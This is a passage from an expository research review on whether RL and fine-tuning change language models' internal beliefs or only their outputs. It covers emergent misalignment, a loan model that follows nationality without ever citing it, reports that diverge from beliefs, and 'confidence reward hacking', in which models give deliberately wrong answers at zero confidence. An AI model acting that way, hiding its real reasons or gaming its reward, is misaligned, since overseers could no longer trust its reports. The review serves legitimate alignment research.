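Three methods changed what the model said but hardly changed its representation of truth: instructing it to be the character, giving it biographical questions and answers to read, and supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona. Open Character Training, a more elaborate procedure, changed that representation more. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also studied "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. These are the results for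 Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training method | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models fine-tuned on in-character answers identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, so failure to learn the role does not explain why they backed down when challenged. They often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character, such as Darwin. In the misaligned model, the shift of 0.28 was for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them, although the training data was about medicine. A Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code showed a similar but smaller shift on atrocity denial.

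The figure for character training is less reliable. It measures how much more the probe scores shifted for the persona's false claims than for false claims the persona would reject, and it comes from an earlier layer of the network. At the layer used for the misaligned model, this gap was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model but only 0.04 with the original probe. The misaligned model's shift was larger when Sturgeon and colleagues used the original probe, so the change of probe doesn't explain it. They concede that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. When challenged, the misaligned models also defended false statements about ordinary facts, for which the probe scores had hardly changed, so defending a statement is an unreliable sign of believing it.

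None of these methods uses an explicit reward. The prompts don't change the weights, and the supervised and misaligned models learned by imitating text. Character training comes closest, because one of its steps is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. DPO's objective is derived from that of RLHF, but DPO learns from fixed pairs of replies instead of sampling new ones and scoring them. Sturgeon and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on descriptions it had written of itself in character, so the change in its representations may not have come from the preference step. The study therefore refutes the general claim that training on outputs can only change what a model says, but it doesn't show whether training with a reward changes representations as fine-tuning on bad medical advice did.

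### Changes that the reward did not ask for

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up, describes an experiment that did use RL. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model read loan applications, wrote out its reasoning about whether the applicant was likely to repay, and recommended approval or rejection. The reward was highest when the recommendation matched the application's label, which was "approve" for every Canadian and "reject" for every American. After about 150 training steps, the model's recommendations followed nationality, and they matched the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

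The model never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned the applicant's nationality in 44% of responses, compared with 43% before training, and usually only when restating the application. Training instead changed how it judged the applicant's finances. For example, when a 65-year-old Canadian man's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called this a minor concern, but it wrote that the risk of default was relatively high when the same man was American.

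The experimenters then tested whether this reasoning affected the recommendations. They took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, swapped the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the original reasoning, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality therefore affected the decision mostly through what the model wrote about the applicant's finances, with only a small direct effect.

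The correctness reward checked only the recommendation, but a policy-gradient update makes every token of a successful response more likely, including the reasoning. This explains how RL could change the written risk assessment even though nobody scored it. It also helps explain why the model didn't state the rule, since RL can't reinforce a reason that the model never writes. The experimenters also tried other rules, such as ones based on age or occupation. RL tended to make the model cite the attribute more often if citing it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones.

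The experiment did not measure whether the model came to believe that Canadians are more likely to repay. The model may have learned only to write the kind of assessment that ends in approval. Asking it for repayment probabilities outside the loan task would be a first step towards distinguishing these possibilities. The result also comes from a single chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality.

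RL on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. In any one round of this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the best strategy against someone who always cooperates is to defect every round. The model learned to defect. It also became more selfish on tasks it had not trained on, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides alone how to divide a sum of money, and a questionnaire about narcissism.

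Jiao and colleagues suggest that the training shifted underlying social preferences. The change affected several kinds of question, so the model had not just memorised a move for one game. But all of their measures are behavioural, and they test the model's preferences rather than its beliefs. The model could have become more selfish while its beliefs about the world stayed the same, or it could have learned to treat every such test as a contest for points.

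### What becomes of information the reward ignores

The sales assistant raises the more general question of what happens to something a model already represents when its reward no longer depends on it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied this in small artificial worlds where they could calculate the correct belief state exactly. They trained transformers to predict sequences of symbols produced by a process with two hidden variables, then rewarded answers that depended on only one of them. This is like teaching a model to infer both rain and wind from the weather record, then rewarding it only for forecasting rain.

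The outcome depends on whether training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{q(h,a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $h$ is the history so far and $q(h,a)$ is the expected reward for answer $a$. If two answers have the same expected reward, the exponential term is the same for both and cancels from their ratio. A starting model that gives them 30% and 10% will still prefer the first by three to one after training. If that preference depended on the wind, the trained model must go on using what it knows about the wind. Without the penalty, every way of dividing probability between the two answers earns the same reward, and nothing in the objective preserves the dependence.

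Experiments supported this. At ordinary penalty strengths, the networks kept the starting model's preferences between equally rewarded answers. Without the penalty, the policy-gradient methods in the main world settled on one answer regardless of the unrewarded variable, although a probe could still recover most of the information about that variable. Similarly, after supervised fine-tuning, information relevant to the next symbol remained 98% as decodable, while the decision's sensitivity to the unrewarded variable fell to 15% of its original level. Li and colleagues call this rerouting. Information disappeared almost completely only when they applied strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, for 50,000 steps, and then only if the information was not needed to earn the reward or predict the next symbol.

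Liang and colleagues think rerouting happened in their sales assistant, which still had the product facts but no longer based its reply on them. Li and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible, since they found the same separation with a measure that doesn't rely on asking the model. However, they used artificial sequences, and the language models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters. In the language models, removing the penalty exaggerated the original preferences instead of erasing them, so the small networks are not a reliable guide to how larger models will behave.

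Two studies of truthfulness suggest that training can change a model's output much more than its internal mechanisms. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that a probe fitted before RL could still separate true from false after a model's honesty had collapsed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found a similar pattern when training improved behaviour. It compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same pretrained weights but newer post-training. The newer model agreed with users' mistakes about a tenth as often, but the overlap between the network components involved in such agreement and those involved in lying barely changed. Post-training combines several methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reward.

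### Where beliefs did change

There is also evidence that RL changes beliefs, but most of it infers them from outputs. The clearest case of damage comes from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), which examined RL without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. If the right answer is 15 but the model answers 12 in six of ten attempts, training rewards 12 and the model will give that answer more often. In the experiment, performance improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers had become steadily less accurate before the collapse. When the experimenters excluded the questions whose majority answer was wrong, performance remained stable.

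These majority answers are beliefs in the sense that the model is disposed to assert them. The reward depended only on whether the model agreed with itself, so the model had no reason to hide a better answer, and there is no obvious gap like the one in the shop between belief and sales talk. A probe might still have found traces of the correct answers.

Reward can also improve a model's stated beliefs. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trained a model to write down its beliefs about its surroundings during long tasks, including how certain it was, in words. Part of the reward depended on whether these beliefs were correct, and their correctness score rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 during RL. Supervised training had already taught the model the format, so the improvement was in content. The model may have formed a better picture of its surroundings, or it may have become better at writing down a picture it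 already had. Better stated beliefs also don't guarantee better decisions. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents committed to an answer while their own stated beliefs still left several candidates open.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured an internal signal before and after RL. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model to predict documents written as though some statement, usually a false one, were true. Each document began with the statement in a special tag, and the aim was for the model to accept any new statement in the tag as fact. They then used RL to reward answers that acted on the statement without citing the tag as the source. To get the internal signal, they translated the activity of the model's middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared.

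In the original model, a false statement in the tag made these words prominent. After the document training, the signal was about as low for false statements as for true ones, and it stayed low after RL. So the model's internal treatment of false statements changed while it was learning to predict text, before RL began. RL mainly stopped the model from naming its source. Sutradhar and Roger warn that their behavioural tests became harder to trust after RL, because RL had rewarded the same behaviour that they count as belief in their main test.

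## Does earning high reward require an accurate model of the world?

One reply to the critics is that, although reward depends only on what a system does, a system cannot act well in demanding tasks without working out the relevant facts. For example, a doctor paid only for cures still has to diagnose patients. On this view, training on reward can produce accurate internal models even though it does not reward them directly.

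The argument is easiest to test where part of the world stays hidden, because theorists can calculate exactly what an ideal agent would believe.

### What an agent needs from its history

A task is partially observable if the agent cannot see the full state of the world. The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of hidden states $s$, actions $a$, observations $o$, a reward and two sets of probabilities. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s')$ is the chance of observing $o$ in state $s'$. The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far, and in principle the best action could depend on all of it.

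The belief state $b(s)$ is the probability of each hidden state given that history. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'')\sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the old belief and the action. The factor $O(o \mid s')$ then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

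The classic example is the Tiger problem, one of the tasks that Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) use in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the treasure door earns 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and the agent can pay 1 to listen for the tiger. Suppose that listening points to the correct door 85% of the time, the tiger stays where it is, and the game ends when a door opens. The agent starts at 50%. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to 85%. If it hears the same again, the belief becomes

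$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

| Reports of "left" minus reports of "right" | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 |

With a lead of two reports, opening the right door already has a positive expected reward. But listening again and continuing sensibly has a higher one, about 7.8, so the best policy is to listen until one side leads by three.

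The reports "left, right, left, left" and "left, left" both produce a belief of 97%. The two histories differ, but every future report and reward has the same probability after either, so the same plan is best. This holds in any POMDP. The belief state fixes the probability of everything that can happen next under any plan, so an optimal agent can discard the rest of its history. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. (The reward here depends on the doors and the tiger, though designers can also define a reward on the belief state itself.)

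An agent doesn't have to use a particular summary of the evidence just because that summary is sufficient. It could play perfectly by counting reports, without computing a probability. It could also play perfectly with the wrong probabilities. If it thought its hearing was 80% accurate, a lead of two reports would make it 94% confident instead of 97%, but it would still listen until one side led by three and would earn the same reward. The agent can therefore earn the maximum reward in this game without being calibrated, although it must keep track of the evidence.

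### Do networks trained on reward learn belief states?

A recurrent network processes observations one at a time, combining its internal memory, called the hidden state, with each new observation to produce a new hidden state. The Bayes update does the same with a belief state. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) asked whether training on reward makes the hidden state resemble the belief state. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to predict the return from each action and, during training, estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the true belief state, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

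In one task, an agent at the start of a corridor sees whether the treasure at the far end lies up or down, and must remember this for 50 steps. The maze has 102 possible states before the end, so a perfect memory would contain about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 earned the maximum return. Return and mutual information also rose together, though less closely, in a task where an agent climbs a mountain using noisy readings of its altitude.

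Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the network's hidden state gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four extra variables, the network still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. The transformers that Li and colleagues studied kept most of the information that earned no reward, perhaps because they had first learned to predict it.

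In the neuroscience paper *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) modelled an experiment in which a mouse smells an odour and, on 90% of trials, receives a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. On the other 10%, no drink comes, so while the mouse waits, it cannot tell whether the drink is late or will never arrive. Hennig and colleagues divided this situation into 25 hidden states and trained small recurrent networks only to predict future reward.

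A linear readout of a trained 50-unit network explained 67% of the variance in the correct beliefs. It explained 41% in untrained networks, because even random connections preserve traces of recent input. A successful readout is therefore weak evidence that training created a belief.

The timing of the networks' activity was better evidence. If 2.8 seconds pass without a drink, the correct belief returns to "waiting for the next odour". Networks trained on a version in which the drink sometimes didn't come mostly returned to their resting state soon after that point. Learning this deadline would not have helped networks trained on a version in which the drink always came, and all of them took longer. But networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, even though they encoded the beliefs much less faithfully. The task therefore did not require a belief-like representation,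 although larger networks developed one.

Kuo and colleagues later used a stricter test, checking whether they could translate a network's states into the exact Bayesian ones, and back, so that both changed in the same way and produced the same behaviour. Networks trained only on reward often behaved almost optimally without having compact belief states. Networks that also learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards came closer to the Bayesian solution, even when both kinds of network had optimal policies, and they generalised better. In difficult tasks that required the agent to seek information, only the networks trained to predict learned both good representations and good policies. One such task has eleven options. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the best option, so a reward of 0.3 means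 that option 3 is the best.

Reward may be a poor way to teach an agent a hidden state, even when the task requires knowing it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on sequences of symbols, some chosen by the agent and the rest drawn at random. In the simplest version, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent earns a reward only if the number of 1s ends up even. The agent sees every symbol, so it can calculate the hidden state (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even) with certainty. The task therefore tests memory and calculation, and leaves no uncertainty for a belief state to represent.

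With a weak RL method, the agents did no better than random play on this task, and a probe could not find the state. A stronger method improved both results. Allchin then generated 153 new tasks and confirmed that the network could represent the state in each when trained directly to do so. In 103 of them, no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent has to keep a running record of the whole sequence. RL failed to produce a recoverable representation of the state in 86 of those 103.

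Most of these failures came with low reward. The probe failed on 106 tasks in the full set, and agents reached 85% of the best possible return in only two of them. So agents rarely earned high reward without tracking the state, which supports the reply to the critics. But training on reward often didn't lead them to track it. This may be because the final reward carries almost no information about whether an early choice was good, unless the agent reacts to what comes later, since a single random symbol late in the sequence makes odd and even equally likely. Tracking the state also did not guarantee high reward. In one task the probe recovered the state well, but the agents achieved only 41% of the best return.

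### From competence at many goals to a world model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which they summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a regulator that does the same thing in every state can count as a "model". In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy.

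Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that counts against Brooks's view. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out how its environment responds to actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate, with bounded error, of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

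The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and rules that do not change. The agent sees the full state, and it always chooses the same action for a given goal and history.

A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

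The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its chance of success must satisfy the regret bound

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof extracts probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and we want to recover this figure without watching the door. We ask the robot to push the door ten times and achieve one of two outcomes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. The robot must commit to an outcome with its first move, say by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than". It cannot influence how often a push works, so it does best to choose the more likely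 outcome.

The chance of more than six openings is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than" for every $k$ up to 6 and "at most" from 7. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the robot's policy reflects a probability of about 0.7. More pushes give a more precise estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition model.

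An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be. With $\delta = 0.4$, the robot may choose the less likely outcome only if its probability is at least 60% of the other's. At $k = 7$ the probabilities are 38% and 62%, so a mistake is allowed. At $k = 8$ they are 15% and 85%, so it is not. The robot must therefore switch at 7 or 8. In general, if a transition has probability $p$ and the procedure recovers the estimate $\hat p$, Richens and colleagues prove that

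$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. Even with $\delta = 0.9$, it is about 0.03 at depth 5,001, so an agent that fails often can still need an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing some outcome, the bound at depth 51 with $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the competence requirement while knowing nothing about the outcome, which matters if the outcome is a dangerous side effect.

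Competence at every goal up to depth $n$ is a strong assumption, but the proof needs competence at only a small set of these goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the regret bound because they failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

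The theorem does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has to reach its goal at the next step, even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. If pushing a door works better than pulling it, the agent should push whether pushing works 90% of the time or 20%. An agent has to distinguish these cases only if its goals add up many outcomes.

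The theorem also applies less to language models than the paper's title suggests. When a language model answers a single question, its environment is only the text so far, and each action adds to that text. The model could predict the effect of every action perfectly without knowing any medicine or geography. The theorem applies more directly to a model that runs code, operates a browser or controls a machine, because those actions have consequences that the model must anticipate.

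The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy determines one, so the information must be present somewhere in the network's activations. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the recovered model is accurate, but it is still an open question whether the network relies on it as a belief.

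### Hidden states and randomised agents

The original proof left out agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For agents that randomise, $\delta$ must be below one half. An agent that chose between "at most" and "more than" by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the world. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that do not randomise, much simpler goals are enough. These goals need to join only two sequences with "or", and the error can fall faster as they get deeper.

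The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it covers an agent for which every state looks the same. Such an agent can still push the sticky door ten times by wandering at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach the door. Its only real decision is the first one, between "at most" and "more than", and it needs the right probability to make that decision well. As Cifuentes points out, an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. A penalty for taking a long time might make the result false.

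The result also depends on defining goals by what happens in the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying state of the world. Approval-based reward has a similar problem, because earning it requires a model of the facts only where they affect the rater's judgement.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes a different route that leads back to belief states. Here the agent bets on whether an event will happen after a given series of actions, and it has to do well only on average. Suppose the event has an 80% chance and the agent makes the wrong bet a fraction $w$ of the time. Its success rate is then $0.8 - 0.6w$, which falls short of the best possible rate by a proportion of

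$$\delta = \frac{0.6w}{0.8} = 0.75w$$

If this shortfall is only 3%, the agent bets wrongly at most 4% of the time. Bets close to 50–50 constrain the agent much less, because a wrong bet reduces its expected reward only slightly.

The same calculation shows why the agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, the agent must bet the same way after both, and its average shortfall is at least 37.5% however it bets. Low regret therefore requires memory that distinguishes the histories, as a belief state would. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines a related case, in which the agent isn't told which environment it is in, so anything it knows about how that environment works must be in its memory.

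Nayebi also proves that these bets do not, in general, reveal the agent's probabilities. An agent makes the same bet whether it thinks an event is 60% or 90% likely, much as the two Tiger players behaved identically with different beliefs. To recover the probability, we have to let the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with a range of known odds, and see where its preference changes, as the door test does by varying $k$. More broadly, reward forces an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

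### What a single task leaves out

A game-playing agent has one fixed task, so on this reasoning it should need only a partial model. Christopher Grimm, André Barreto and colleagues made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call a model value-equivalent to the environment if both give the same result when the agent calculates

$$r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,v(s')$$

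for every policy $\pi$ and every value function $v$ in some chosen sets. Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected immediate reward, $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the chance of moving to $s'$ under the policy, $v(s')$ is how much the agent values arriving there, and $\gamma$ discounts the future.

Suppose a move leads to place A half the time, to B 30% of the time and to C 20% of the time. If A and B are each worth 10 and C is worth nothing, the move is worth 8. A model that sends the agent to B 80% of the time and never to A also gives 8, so the error does no harm in this task. If the task changes so that A is worth nothing, the true value falls to 3 but the model still gives 8. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the sets of policies and value functions grow, until only the true model is left. This fits the world-model theorem, in which varied goals require an accurate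 model. For a limited set of aims, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that competence implies a model of the actions relevant to those aims.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is a practical example of a system that uses a value-equivalent model. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level without being given the rules. The model it plans with is trained to predict rewards, the value of positions and promising moves, not to reproduce the board or screen. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and colleagues tested whether the model could evaluate policies, or ways of playing, that MuZero had not used. Its predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from those that had generated the training data. MuZero's planning partly avoids this problem by favouring moves to which its policy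 already gives a high probability, where the model is more reliable. A system can therefore earn high reward even if its model would be inaccurate about what would happen under many other policies.

Cognitive scientists have a parallel dispute about natural selection. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that evolution favours perceptions that track fitness over perceptions that track truth. For example, if too little and too much salt are both harmful, an animal that sees only "good" and "bad" amounts can outcompete one that sees only "more" and "less". In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues prove that if fitness functions are drawn at random, the fitness-tracking strategy wins with a probability of at least $(N-3)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of perceptual categories. With eleven categories, this lower bound is 80%. Berke,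 Walter-Terrill and colleagues reply in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that animals have many changing needs and cannot evolve new perception for each, since an animal must use the same eyes whether it is thirsty or hungry. In their simulations, accurate perception won out as the number of goals grew. Hoffman's argument is strongest for a single fixed payoff, which is also where value equivalence permits the most distortion.

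### An accurate model and a truthful report

Even a chatbot with a perfect model of the world could tell people false things. Suppose the maintenance robot also writes its owner a note about the sticky door, and the owner rewards notes that describe the door as reliable. The robot does best if it plans as though a push succeeds 70% of the time, because its success depends on the real door, but writes 95% in the note. A better model would improve its planning without changing the note. The sales assistant in Liang and colleagues' shop may have been in this position, if its quiz answers fairly measure what it believed.

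An agent's reports can also differ from its actions when false reports carry no penalty. The base agents in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* wrote down which answers they considered possible before each step. Sometimes they wrote down a single answer when they had too little evidence to rule out the others. Their stated belief was then wrong, and they committed to an answer on 72 to 99% of those turns. In one group of tasks, though, most of their premature answers came while they were still listing several possibilities, which means they ignored their stated beliefs.

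We could check the figure in the robot's note by comparing it with the probability implied by the robot's choices between "at most" and "more than" in the door test. This works only if the robot's success in those choices depends on how often the door really opens. If it depended on the owner's opinion of the door, as the note's success does, the choices could be as misleading as the note. Yamin and colleagues made a simpler check of this kind when they compared diagnoses with stated probabilities.

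## Can a reward make stating one's true confidence the best strategy?

The maintenance robot exaggerated in its note because its owner rewarded good news about the door. The owner could instead wait for the next push and reward the robot for how well its stated probability fitted the result. Some ways of doing this still favour exaggeration. Suppose the robot states a probability of $q$ and earns $q$ if the door opens and $1-q$ if it doesn't. The door opens 70% of the time, so the robot earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by writing 70%, but 0.70 by writing 100%.

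### Scores that favour the true probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome $a$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, so as a reward it takes a minus sign. If the event has probability $p$, the expected reward for stating $q$ is

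$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$, so only the true probability maximises the expected reward. For the door, writing 70% has an expected reward of −0.21, and writing 95% has one of −0.27. The logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

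The "true" probability here depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the door opens 90% of the time in dry weather and 50% in wet weather, and the two are equally common. A robot that always writes 70% is calibrated and scores −0.21 on average, but one that checks the weather and writes 90% or 50% accordingly scores −0.17, which is better. A proper score therefore rewards better information as well as honest reporting.

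### Rewarding the answer as well

A language model usually chooses an answer before stating its confidence in it, so rewarding it with the Brier score alone can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose its best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21, while giving an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, has a reward of 0.

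Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding 1 for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If $a$ is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The added term doesn't depend on $q$, so honest confidence is still best for any given answer. With $q=p$, the expected reward is

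$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The expected reward, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model does best to give the answer it thinks most likely. If it thinks one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another 30%, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

This argument fails if the log score replaces the Brier score. The expected reward for an honest report becomes $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which at $p=0.3$ is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence, which earns a reward of 0.

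| Reward | Best answer, stated honestly at 30% | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence near 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | 0 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than the model's best answer whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 65%, or below 50% with the doubled Brier score.

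### Confidence reward hacking

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. After training with the log score, it gave invalid answers almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect and its accuracy was zero. After training with the Brier score, it predicted 34% of draws correctly. The log score did not cause a similar collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score.

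*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names the problem "confidence reward hacking" and works out which rewards avoid it. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The paper requires that $f$ never fall and $g$ never rise as confidence increases, that reporting true confidence earn the highest expected reward, and that an honest model's expected reward never fall as its chance of being right increases.

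The last requirement, that a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, is met as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. The expected reward for an honest report is $pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$, and its derivative is $f(p)-g(p)+pf'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)$. Honest reporting is best only if the last two terms sum to zero, which leaves $f(p)-g(p)$. The log version fails this test because, at 10% confidence, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one earns ln 0.9 = −0.11. Under RLCR, a right answer at that confidence earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01.

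Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty for a wrong answer leads to the same family of rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so that answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. We can treat a stated confidence of $c$ as a decision to answer at every threshold below $c$ and abstain at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the rewards across thresholds, with any non-negative weights that keep the total finite, gives a reward that meets their conditions. With a weight of $2(1-t)$, the total is $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

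Tan and colleagues also produced hacking on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, so some questions lacked the facts needed to answer them. The model's accuracies at three levels of difficulty were as follows.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
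| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

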